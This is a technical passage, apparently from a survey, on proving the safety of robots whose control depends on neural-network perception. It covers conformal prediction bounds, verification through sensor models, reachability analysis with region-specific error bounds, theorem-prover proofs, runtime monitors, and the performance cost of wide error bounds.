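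Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway. It also made the prediction sets larger, and the robot got stuck when no action was safe for every label in a set. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that used only the network's best guess. At the higher levels, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield, under which it never got stuck. Scarbro and colleagues leave open what a stuck robot should do. It could take another picture, stop or call a human operator.

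Their coverage applies to single images, and they do not prove a bound on the probability that the shielded robot has an accident. Even a guarantee for a single action would require calibration images from the states the shielded robot visits, but theirs came from random positions on the taxiway. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly, much as Jahanshahi and Chen do, and leave both guarantees to future work.

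### How far one calibration can stray

The 95% in these guarantees is an average over both the possible new runs and the possible sets of calibration runs that the engineers could have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the true coverage changes each time the procedure is repeated with new calibration data, and only the average is sure to reach the target. A manufacturer usually calibrates once and then sells the machine with that bound, so the bound's true coverage may be below 95%.

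How much the coverage varies is known exactly. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the true coverage of the p-th smallest score follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and M + 1 − p. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to Vovk (2012). When (M + 1)(1 − δ) is a whole number, the mean is 1 − δ and the variance is δ(1 − δ)/(M + 2), the formula given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a target of 95%, this gives:

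| Calibration runs | Score used as the bound | Standard deviation of true coverage | Coverage reached by 19 in 20 calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th (largest) | 4.8 points | 85.4% |
| 99 | 95th | 2.2 points | 91.0% |
| 500 | 476th | 1.0 point | 93.3% |
| 999 | 950th | 0.7 points | 93.8% |

The finite bound obtained from three minutes of driving therefore has a 5% chance of failing in more than one run in seven. With Jahanshahi and Chen's 500 runs, the bound's failure rate depends much less on which runs happened to be sampled.

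Small miss rates are more sensitive to which runs are used for calibration. With 999 runs and a target of 1 miss in 1,000, the bound is the largest score. The true miss rate is then above 1 in 1,000 in 37% of calibrations and above 3 in 1,000 in 5% of them. Testing N runs without a violation gives the same limit of about 3/N at 95% confidence, so conformal prediction provides no more certainty than counting violations. However, it can choose the bound from the data, while plain testing needs a bound fixed in advance.

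Engineers who want a guarantee for their particular calibration set can use a higher-ranked score as the bound. They choose both a coverage and a confidence, such as 95% confidence that the true coverage is at least 95%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* gives a simple correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/2M), where β is the permitted risk of a bad calibration. With δ and β both at 5%, this correction needs about 640 runs to give a finite bound. Calculating directly with the Beta distribution takes fewer, and 59 runs are enough if the bound is their largest score, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

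### Averages that hide the hard cases

The guarantee also averages over the conditions of the new run, so the bound can fail often in rare fog, and more calibration runs don't change this. If 4% of runs are foggy and the bound fails in all of those and in 1% of the clear ones, the overall miss rate is 4.96% and the 95% guarantee still holds. There is also no guarantee for a particular state, such as the last metre before the obstacle.

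Yang and colleagues calibrate at each grid state, so their bound applies to each state separately. But it still averages over whatever they count as sensor noise, which would include fog.

Calibrating each group of cases separately is a partial remedy. The rank argument then holds within each group, but each group needs enough data. A finite 95% bound for fog requires at least 19 foggy runs, so if 4% of runs are foggy, engineers have to record about 475 runs. They also have to decide beforehand to treat fog as a group, and recognise it during operation. Conformal bounds can also vary with the state, an idea that Scarbro and colleagues credit to Waite and colleagues (2025).

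Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, apply conformal prediction to a robot that must keep the robot it follows in its camera's view. Perception errors are largest when the leader is near the edge of the picture, where an error is also most likely to make the follower lose sight of it. They divide the states into three regions by how close the estimate is to the limits of distance and view. For each region, a run's score is its largest error while the estimate was in that region. They allow a miss probability of 1% near the limits, 10% in the intermediate region and 45% in the safest one.

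In 100 simulated trials, the follower succeeded in 95% with these bounds, which came from 450 calibration runs. With a single bound for all states, it succeeded in 23% when the bound came from the safest region and in 73% when it came from the riskiest. The bound from the safest region was too small near the edge of the picture. The bound from the riskiest region was so large that the filter often found no permitted action, even where the leader was in plain view.

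The formal guarantee for the method with three regions is only 44%, since the three miss probabilities add up to 56%. Suganda and Hu explain the gap by noting that a miss well inside the safe region rarely leads to a violation, while the proof counts every miss as a violation. Most of the 56% comes from the region where they chose to tolerate misses because misses do little harm there. A proof that accounted for this would have to bound the size of a miss, which conformal prediction does not do.

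All of these figures also assume that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption for one kind of change. It presents a calibration method for object detection that stays valid when the robot visits different states from those in the calibration data.

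## Bounding the error by modelling the sensor

Bounds from labelled data rest either on estimated smoothness constants or, with conformal prediction, on accepting occasional misses of unknown size. Engineers can avoid both problems if they can describe mathematically which images a state produces. A sensor model g is a formula or program that computes the image from the state x and a few other quantities z, such as the height of the sun. If z can take any value in a set Z, the error bound for a region X of states is

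ε = max ‖q(g(x, z)) − x‖ over all x in X and all z in Z

where q is the perception network, as before. Unlike the real camera, g is known completely, so a computer can bound this maximum over every state and condition, including those that nobody has sampled. The result is a theorem about g. It applies to the real machine if the camera produces only images that g can also produce.

### Carrying bounds through a network

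The states in X are infinitely many, so no program can try them all. Neural network verification encloses the network's output instead. A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear function, often max(0, s). Weighted sums of straight-line bounds are again straight-line bounds. If s lies between l < 0 and r > 0, two straight lines also enclose the non-linear function:

λs ≤ max(0, s) ≤ r(s − l)/(r − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

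For example, let x be the true distance to the obstacle minus 10 m, and let it range from −1 to 1. Suppose that the sensor model and the perception network together have two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), x̂ = a − 0.8b

The estimate is exact beyond 10 m and too high at shorter distances. At 9 m the network outputs 9.2 m, so the true error ranges from 0 to 0.2 m.

The crudest method keeps only the range of each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so x̂ lies between −0.8 and 1. This ignores that x̂ depends on x, and the error could be anything from −1.8 to 2 m. Straight lines keep the dependence. With λ = 0.5 they are

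0.5x ≤ a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

The weight of b is negative, so the upper bound on x̂ combines the upper line for a with the lower line for b. This gives x̂ ≤ 0.9x + 0.5, and the opposite choice gives x̂ ≥ 0.9x − 0.4. Subtracting x puts the error between −0.5 and 0.6 m. Verifiers also tune the slopes, and setting λ = 0.625 in the lower line for b reduces the upper error bound from 0.6 to 0.5 m.

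Splitting the range at x = 0 gives much tighter bounds. On each half, both neurons are exactly linear, and the bounds match the true error range of 0 to 0.2 m. Branch and bound automates this by splitting wherever the enclosure is too loose to decide the question. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and processing them takes most of the computing time.

In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes the lines for one layer into those for the next. The same method works for the other operations in a renderer. For example, perspective requires a curve like 1/x, which can be bounded below by a tangent and above by a chord.

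### A learned model of the runway camera

TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing camera, has become a standard test case. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied it in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. The state is the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates.

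No formula is known for generating pictures of a runway, so the image model is a trained generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN pairs a generator, which produces images, with a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator used here takes p, θ and two further numbers, which account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and existing verifiers can handle this network.

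Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle in each. The gap between these angles and the correct one bounds 0.74 times the position error plus 0.44 times the heading error, which is the only combination of errors that affects this controller. The method doesn't give an ε in metres. They proved that, for images from the generator, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small.

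Katz and colleagues simplified the problem in several ways to make the proof feasible. They reduced the original 200×360 colour images to 8×16 greyscale and replaced the first generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Katz and colleagues also restricted the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced artefacts near the limits. All 10,000 training images came from one 200 m stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for future work.

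A generator that produces fewer kinds of image can only tighten the bound, so a poor sensor model makes the theorem look better. Katz and colleagues trained and rejected one generator that seemed to produce only views between the dashes. A proof based on it would not have covered images with a dash in them, and the verifier would not have detected the omission.

They caught the problem with a separate check that finds the generated image closest to each training image. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. In the worst match for the generator they kept, the runway edge was at a slightly different angle in the two images. The check is useful for comparing generators, but it uses the training images, so it doesn't measure how well a generator covers new ones.

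The two extra inputs have no physical meaning either, so nobody can say which conditions ±0.8 covers. Akinwande and colleagues address this with a model whose extra input is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. They trained it on 32×32 colour images of a simulated car approaching an obstacle. The model has under 29,000 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Verification took 550 GPU-hours and settled 82% of the 10,000 cells of distance and speed, either by proving that the car stops in time or by finding a collision. Settling every cell for an earlier greyscale version, which used a GAN as the camera, took 1,043 GPU-hours. About 35% of its cells contained a collision, but in roughly 32% of the states even full braking could not prevent one.

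More accurate perception was harder to verify. A small convolutional network had an average distance error of 0.38 m, and the verifier proved 120 cells safe in 10 GPU-hours. A larger network with an attention mechanism had an average error of 0.17 m, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe in the same time.

### Images from geometry

A renderer based on geometry needs no training. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) start from an image of a flat scene and calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. For example, a pixel near the edge of a stop sign may go from black to white and then to grey as the camera turns. Their program samples the curve of the pixel's value against the camera's movement, fits straight lines above and below it, and then moves the lines outwards by the most that the curve could cross them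 between samples. That last step needs a limit on the curve's slope, which is proved from the projection formula rather than estimated.

They applied the method to a network that decides whether a runway is visible. They could certify that its answer stays the same under camera shifts of up to 10 cm for 16% of the test images, and under rotations of up to 1° for 1%. The network was not trained for robustness, and it doesn't necessarily fail on the images without a certificate. The method keeps the light and texture of the original image and does not model parallax or objects that block the view.

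Things in a scene usually move separately, which one transformation of the whole image can't represent. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, therefore cut the scene into parts and bound each part's pixels under its own rotation or shift. They then put the parts back together. For one part in front of a background, the pixel value is

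α · (colour of the part) + (1 − α) · (colour of the background)

where α is 1 where the part covers the pixel and 0 where it doesn't. Near a moving edge both α and the colour are uncertain, so the verifier needs straight-line bounds for their product as well.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on three standard control problems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a two-link arm called Acrobot. With 100×100 colour images, bounding the images for one set of states took between 4 and 26 seconds. Only the positions of the parts vary in these images. The network maps pixels directly to an action without estimating the state, so the method bounds the next state rather than an estimation error. They say that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

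*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) handles much richer scenes. It represents a scene as coloured, partly transparent blobs called Gaussian splats, which software can fit to photographs of a real place. The program computes lower and upper limits for every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. One test used a simulated airport with 878,217 blobs and rotated the camera by up to 0.001 radians, or 0.06°, about one axis. The computation took 20 minutes at 160×160 pixels. The average gap between the limits was 0.40, on a scale where 1.73 means a pixel could have any colour, while randomly sampled views differed by only 0.02.

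In that test, the limits are valid but about 20 times too wide. Li and colleagues compute limits only for the image and haven't yet passed them to a perception network, which would widen them further.

### A bound in millimetres

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, obtain an explicit ε by restricting the scene to one flat object of known shape. Their renderer projects the corners of each polygon onto the sensor and colours a pixel white if it lies inside. The perception network, which estimates the camera's position and orientation, learns from these rendered images. Its largest error on a regular grid of poses is ε₀. Every other pose lies within a distance η of a grid pose, so the same step as in Yang and colleagues' grid method gives

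ε = ε₀ + η(1 + L_g L_q)

L_g and L_q are the smoothness constants of the renderer and the network. (The published formula has an extra term for different poses that produce the same image. The experiments set it to zero, and the argument works without it.)

For a road sign up to 1.5 m away, ε₀ is 375 mm, η is 50 mm and L_q is 0.165. With L_g = 1, the bound is 434 mm, and the bound on rotation is 21.8°. For a model of runway markings, 30 cm by 10 cm and 1.2 to 4 m away, the bounds are 2,033 mm and 31.5°. A program that used no camera and always reported the centre of the permitted region would have smaller bounds, 1,637 mm and 20°. The network's median error on the markings is only 128 mm, so a small number of bad poses determine the bound.

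L_g = 1 is also a problem because the images contain only black and white pixels. An arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel, so no finite L_g exists. At a distance of 750 mm, a 50 mm sideways movement shifts the sign by about 36 pixels and flips roughly 18,000 pixels if the sign appears as a filled shape. The image then changes by √18,000, or 134, while L_g = 1 allows only 50. Correcting this adds about 14 mm to the bound of 434 mm, and more at closer range. The published bound is therefore probably close to a valid one, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Counting the pixels that can flip between neighbouring grid poses would repair the argument.

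Allowing real images to differ from the rendered ones in up to n pixels adds L_q√n to the error bound. For the sign, 10,000 altered pixels, about 3% of the image, add only 16.5 mm. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that this allowance doesn't cover a large object in front of the sign or a change in overall lighting.

A classical geometric method had a median error of 3.7 mm on the sign, compared with 57 mm for the certified network. But the geometric method gave no usable answer for 16% of the poses, and some of its answers were wrong by up to 66°.

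The table shows one case from each of five works. The time for the road sign is the number of grid poses multiplied by the rendering time per image.

| Work | Scene and images | What the method bounds | Computing time | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Simulated runway, 8×16 greyscale | Steering angle | Not reported | Weather, time of day, stretch of runway |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Simulated braking, 32×32 colour | Whether the car stops in time | 550 GPU-hours for 82% of cells | Everything except the car's state and the sun's height |
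| Estornell and colleagues | Acrobot, 100×100 colour | Next state | 26 s for the image bounds | Lighting, background, shapes |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated airport, 160×160 colour | Pixel colours | 20 min | Lighting and all objects |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Road sign, 640×480 black and white | Position to 434 mm, rotation to 21.8° | About 1.5 h to render the grid | Shape of the sign, camera settings, full visibility |

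### Is the new assumption easier to support?

A direct error bound assumes that the network's error on real images never exceeds ε. With a sensor model, this bound can be proved, but the proof assumes that every real image taken in state x equals g(x, z) for some z in Z. Given the calculation, the new assumption implies the old one, but the old one doesn't imply the new one, because a network may judge the distance correctly in an image that the model could never produce. The sensor model therefore requires a stronger assumption, and it is an improvement only if there is better evidence for that assumption than for the direct bound.

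For a flat sign, the sensor model is probably accurate. Anyone can measure the sign and calibrate the camera, and the laws of projection are not in doubt. The remaining differences, such as blur and dirt, alter some pixels, which engineers can count in any real image taken from a known pose. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their renderer with a real camera, the positions of the sign's corners in the two images differed by at most about 3 pixels.

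With a learned generator, the evidence is labelled images, as it is for a direct error bound, but the images have to support a stronger claim, which is false if read literally. Even when given the correct state and sun height, the model of Akinwande and colleagues produces colour values that are typically off by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this is a distance of about 6.5 in the units that Katz and colleagues use. Both sets of images are simulated, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

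One remedy is to verify the network on every image within some distance of a generated one, and Katz and colleagues plan to combine their generator with noise in this way. At a distance of 6.5, however, the proof would probably fail, because it would have to cover every change of that size, including the most harmful one.

It is much easier to test whether the network's output for a real image lies in the range the verifier computed for that state. That range is a perception contract, so this is an ordinary conformance test, and it yields only the kind of evidence that a direct error bound would have. The sensor model then mainly suggests how the bound should vary with the state. The proof no longer covers states between the samples, because the test hasn't shown that the model is accurate at those states.

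Comparing the images themselves doesn't involve the perception network, so if engineers retrain the network, they can verify the new version against the same sensor model without collecting more images. With a direct error bound, they would have to measure the error again.

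## Computing where a fixed controller can go under the bound

An MR-CBF filter builds the error bound into the controller. Often the controller already exists, perhaps as a trained neural network, and engineers only want to know whether it is safe when the perception error can reach ε. Reachability analysis, sketched earlier for a single starting point, answers this in a loop:

1. Start with the set of states in which the machine may begin.
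2. Widen the set by ε to get every estimate the perception system could report.
3. Calculate every action the controller could take on those estimates.
4. Put the states and actions through the dynamics to get the set one step later.
5. Check whether that set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, go back to step 2, until the time horizon ends.

If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe up to the horizon. If one does, either the controller is unsafe or the calculation was too coarse.

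### Three steps of the running example

Suppose the vehicle starts between 9 and 10 m from the obstacle, ε is 1 m, and the controller drives at 0.5(d̂ − 3) m/s. The estimate d̂ then lies between 8 and 11 m, and the speed between 2.5 and 4 m/s. In 0.1 s the vehicle covers between 0.25 and 0.4 m, so its new distance from the obstacle is at least 9 − 0.4 = 8.6 m and at most 10 − 0.25 = 9.75 m.

This range is valid but slightly too wide. It pairs a true distance of 9 m with an estimate of 11 m, which would be an error of 2 m. The exact calculation keeps track of the fact that the estimate depends on the distance. With e as the perception error, the next distance is

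d − 0.05(d + e − 3) = 0.95d + 0.15 − 0.05e

which lies between 8.65 and 9.7 m.

| Time | Distance by simple intervals | Distances that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9 to 10 m | 9 to 10 m |
| 0.1 s | 8.60 to 9.75 m | 8.65 to 9.70 m |
| 0.2 s | 8.21 to 9.52 m | 8.32 to 9.42 m |
| 0.3 s | 7.84 to 9.31 m | 8.00 to 9.14 m |
| 2.2 s | 1.75 to 8.13 m | 4.26 to 5.94 m |

The excess is 10 cm after one step and compounds at each later step. At 2.2 s the simple calculation gives a possible violation of the 2 m minimum, although the vehicle is still more than 4 m away in every possible run. A narrower starting set only delays the false alarm, to 2.7 s for a start at exactly 9 m.

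Verification tools therefore store more than a range. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval, called the remainder, that covers what the polynomial leaves out. The polynomial is exact in the example, but when the controller is a neural network there is always some remainder, and it tends to grow.

### A separate bound for each region

A wide error bound also makes the sets larger, and a single bound for all states has to be wide enough for those where perception is worst. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions and calibrates a bound for each. Geng and colleagues extended the method later that year.

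Suppose the vehicle's camera can be wrong by up to 1 m at distances above 5 m, but only by up to 0.2 m at shorter distances. With these two bounds, the reachable set settles between 2.8 and 3.2 m, instead of between 2 and 4 m with a 1 m bound at every distance.

The bounds come from conformal prediction with whole runs as samples. For region i, a run's score is its largest perception error while the true state is in that region. A run that never enters the region can't break the bound there, so its score can count as zero. Engineers choose a risk δᵢ for each region so that they add up to the total risk δ, and the usual rank rule then gives the bound ηᵢ.

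Splitting the risk among regions requires more data. At a total risk of 5%, the method needs at least 139 runs to give finite bounds for seven regions with equal shares, compared with 19 for a single region.

A fixed controller avoids the circularity of conformal safety filters. The bound affects only the analysis, so the calibration runs can come from the controller under test. The bound can also depend on the true state, which is unavailable to a controller in operation.

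### Why the risks add up

Let Eᵢ be the event that, at some step of a new run, the state is in region i and the error exceeds ηᵢ. Calibration guarantees P(Eᵢ) ≤ δᵢ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound:

P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_M) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_M = δ

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every error in the run stays within the bound for the region where it occurs. The rest of the argument involves no chance. The run starts in the initial set X₀. If the state at step k is in the reachable set X_k, the next state is in X_{k+1}, because the analysis calculated X_{k+1} for every error within the bound. Therefore

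P(x_k ∈ X_k for every k up to T) ≥ 1 − δ

If none of the sets touches an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability.

The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent. This matters because a run with bad images in one region may well have bad images in the next. When the failures occur in the same runs, the sum overstates the risk and the bounds are wider than necessary.

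### Choosing the regions

The proof works for any division into regions, provided that engineers choose the regions and the risks without looking at the runs that set the final bounds. A good division keeps the reachable sets small, but computing those sets for thousands of candidates would take too long. Geng and colleagues minimise a substitute:

Σᵢ wᵢ ηᵢ Σ γᵗ

The inner sum runs over all recorded states in region i, t is the time step of each state, and wᵢ is the number of these states. The factor γ is slightly below 1 to give early errors more weight, because the analysis carries their effect through all later steps.

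The regions are boxes formed by straight cuts through the state space. A genetic algorithm chooses the cuts and the risks. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with mixtures of two survivors, randomly altering some of the mixtures.

The search by Geng and colleagues tends to give more of the risk to regions with large errors, where accepting more misses narrows the bound most. Suganda and Hu instead allowed their leader-following robot the fewest misses where a miss was most dangerous. Both allocations satisfy their respective theorems, but if a car's perception is worst in the corner, the search may put most of the permitted misses where the wall is closest.

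Some boxes contain no recorded states, although the reachable sets may extend into them. The method merges each empty box with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. This is valid if it happens before the final calibration, since a new run will rarely go where no earlier run went. However, the bound for such a box is not based on any measurements made there.

### Merging the branches

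When a reachable set straddles the border between two regions, the tool has to split it and follow each part with its own bound. The parts may split again, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

Waite and colleagues delete a branch when it lies entirely inside another. With seven regions, this cut the average computing time for one small starting interval from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without widening the largest set. A greedier version took 3,096 seconds, but the largest set grew by a third.

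The later method also combines branches that are only similar. Once there are more than B branches, it groups them into B clusters by the midpoints of their sets and replaces each cluster with one enclosing set. It builds this set by averaging the Taylor models in the cluster and widening the remainder until the result contains them all. This merging loses no reachable states, so the proof stays valid.

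Merging branches loses less precision when the branches are similar. Merging 3.0–3.2 m with 3.1–3.4 m adds no distances, while merging 3.0–3.2 m with 4.0–4.2 m adds the 80 cm between them, where the vehicle cannot be.

### Mountain Car and the racing car

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A neural network estimates the car's position from a 400×600 greyscale image, and a second network controls the thrust. Waite and colleagues gave the controller the true velocity, so their result covers only errors in position.

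They recorded 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps with blurred images. The perception network was trained without blurred images, and its errors varied strongly with position. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Since the calibration images were blurred too, the study shows that the method works with a poor network, but not that it works when conditions change after calibration.

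Positions range from −1.2 to 0.6. With a single bound for all states and a total risk of 5%, the widest reachable set measured 0.939, more than half of that range. Using separate bounds for seven equal regions reduced the width to 0.203, and optimising the seven regions reduced it to 0.115. The comparison method, by Cleaveland and colleagues, gives each time step its own bound and produced a width of 0.225. In the later study, Geng and colleagues tuned this method with more data and reduced the width to 0.177.

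Their other study simulates a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner at constant throttle. A network and a particle filter use 21 laser distances to estimate the car's deviation from a reference path. The controller steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimate. The reachable sets therefore branch whenever the sign is uncertain, even without region borders. They used 1,000 of the 4,000 five-second runs for choosing regions, 1,000 for the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner.

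Geng and colleagues plot the bounds for each region but don't list their values. The table gives the results of using these bounds, all at a target of 95%. Coverage is the share of test runs in which every error stayed within its bound.

| Study | Bounds | Total size of the sets | Critical value | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions, equal risks | 4.360 | widest set 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 h |
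| Mountain Car | 3 regions, unequal risks | 6.016 | widest set 0.202 | 96.1% | 100 h |
| Mountain Car | by time step, best result | 5.508 | widest set 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | 9 regions, unequal risks | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm from the wall | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | 4 regions, unequal risks | 2.596 m² | 16.55 cm from the wall | 97.1% | 226 h |
| Racing car | by time step, smallest sets | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm from the wall | 94.6% | 196 h |

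In Mountain Car, using seven regions made the sets 21% smaller in total than using the best time-based bounds, but took about five times the computing. With three regions or fewer, the time-based method did better. In the racing study, the sets shrank by only 0.5%, and the proven distance from the wall grew by about 1 cm. The gain may have been small because most of the branching came from the controller.

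The racing car's coverage is well above 95%, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the union bound. In Mountain Car, the gap between 95.2% and 94.2% is about as large as chance would produce with this much data. Coverage also understates how often the cars stay inside the reachable sets, because a single oversized error counts as a failure even if the car stays inside.

In the racing study, raising the merging limit B from 25 to 100 branches increased the proven distance from the wall from 9 cm to 20.95 cm, and the analysis time from 49 to 109 hours. Raising the limit to 500 branches increased the time to 336 hours but did not change the distance. The car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied, so the later merging does not reduce the proven distance.

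### The end of the horizon and the choice of starts

A result for the first 5 s doesn't cover what happens after that. The careless controller from the first example drives at 0.5(d̂ − 2). If it starts 9 m from the obstacle with a camera that always reads 1 m too long, the vehicle is still 2.03 m away after 4 s. An exact analysis with a 4 s horizon would find no violation, even though the vehicle has crossed the 2 m line by 4.1 s.

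With a worst-case bound, finding an invariant set makes the result hold for all future time steps instead of a finite horizon. Under the careful controller, any distance from 2 to 10 m leads to a distance from 2 to 9.7 m one step later. The second range lies inside the first, so analyzing a single step is enough.

This doesn't work with a conformal bound, which covers only runs no longer than the calibration runs. For a lap with four corners, the union bound gives a guarantee of 80%, and only if the car enters each corner from the same distribution of starting states as in the calibration data.

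The guarantee is also an average over that distribution. Waite and colleagues drew the starting positions uniformly from −0.55 to −0.45, but the sets in their table start from the middle fifth of that interval, −0.51 to −0.49. If all the permitted failures started in that fifth, 25% of the runs starting there would leave the sets. The 95% guarantee does apply to the sets for the whole interval, which they also calculated and plotted. The later Mountain Car table seems to cover the same fifth, since it combines 200 starting intervals of width 0.0001.

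Waite and colleagues leave two problems to future work, calibrating with one controller and deploying another, and carrying a guarantee over from simulation to a real machine. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) reduces the dependence on starting states and controller, but for the prediction error of a learned motion model rather than for perception error. In that method, the starting states and controller affect the prediction error only through the model's inaccuracy, whereas a camera's error depends directly on where the controller takes the machine.

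### Proofs that keep the bound as a symbol

Reachability tools need a numerical value for ε, so a camera with a different ε requires a new analysis. A theorem prover can leave ε as a symbol and prove safety for every value at once. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) does this with the prover KeYmaera for a robot that drives in arcs among moving obstacles.

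In their model, the robot may always brake. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its measured distance from every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)) + ε

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, T its longest reaction time and V the obstacles' top speed. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The third allows for the robot accelerating for time T before it brakes. The last is the bound on the error in the robot's position.

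For a robot moving at 1 m/s among stationary obstacles, with A = b = 1 m/s² and T = 0.05 s, the required distance is 0.60 m with perfect localisation and 0.70 m with a position error of up to 10 cm. An error in the measured speed can increase the required distance much more, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With the same brakes, a speed error of 0.1 m/s adds about 12 cm at 1 m/s and 1 m at 10 m/s.

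The proof uses the invariant that, while the robot is moving, its true distance from every obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b. If one cycle of measuring, deciding and moving preserves this, any number of cycles does, so the theorem holds for any length of time. The researchers had to find the invariants themselves, while the prover carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. The theorem rules out collisions only while the robot is moving, so an obstacle may still run into it after it has stopped.

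The theorem covers every controller that obeys the distance rule, but it doesn't show that a particular controller obeys it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes this as a gap between a verified class of controllers and a concrete one. A runtime monitor can close it by checking each decision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a formula to test whether the proof allows the network's chosen acceleration. If a decision fails such a test, the monitor described by Mitsch and colleagues triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping.

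*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the same combination in simulation to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The symbol in that proof bounds how closely the car reaches its planned waypoints, so the measured 0.2 to 0.4 m is tracking error rather than perception error.

A monitor doesn't know the true position, so it can't check ε directly, but it can detect some violations. If two successive position errors are both within ε, the measured movement differs from the true one by at most 2ε. A measured jump that exceeds the farthest the system could have moved by more than 2ε therefore shows that the bound has failed. A constant offset produces no jump, so this check can't detect it.

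The symbol also eventually needs a value. Mitsch and colleagues note that inserting a probabilistic bound turns the guarantee into a safety probability. The guarantee is then also limited in time again. If the bound comes from 5 s calibration runs, the theorem supports a claim about only 5 s of driving.

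## What wide error bounds cost in performance

A safety theorem can hold for any error bound, including one so wide that the robot never leaves its starting position. Suppose a robot 1.2 m wide must drive through a 2 m gap, and its estimate of its sideways position can be wrong by up to ε in either direction. In the middle of the gap, it has 0.4 m to spare on each side. If ε is 0.5 m, a robot that appears to be in the middle may be hitting a wall, so no estimated position guarantees a safe entry. In general, a robot of width r needs a passage at least r + 2ε wide, which is 2.2 m here. The controller therefore has to keep the robot out of the gap, even if the camera-based estimate is almost always within 5 cm of the true position.

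The running example has the same problem in a milder form. With a bound of ε, the vehicle may stop as far as 2 + 2ε metres from the obstacle. If it must get within 3 metres to do its job, ε can't exceed 0.5 metres.

### Where the loss comes from

Control engineers call this loss conservatism. It has three sources, and they need different remedies.

Wide error bounds reduce performance partly because they are larger than the typical error. The network that Santa Cruz and colleagues certified on runway markings has a median error of 128 mm and a bound of 2,033 mm. A robot that relied on this bound would need a passage about 4 m wider than itself. Better perception and separate bounds for separate regions both reduce this loss, but better mathematics does not if errors can reach the bound. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) needs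 only a one-sided bound, which removes the margin for errors in the harmless direction, but notes that any smaller margin could let the true safety condition fail.

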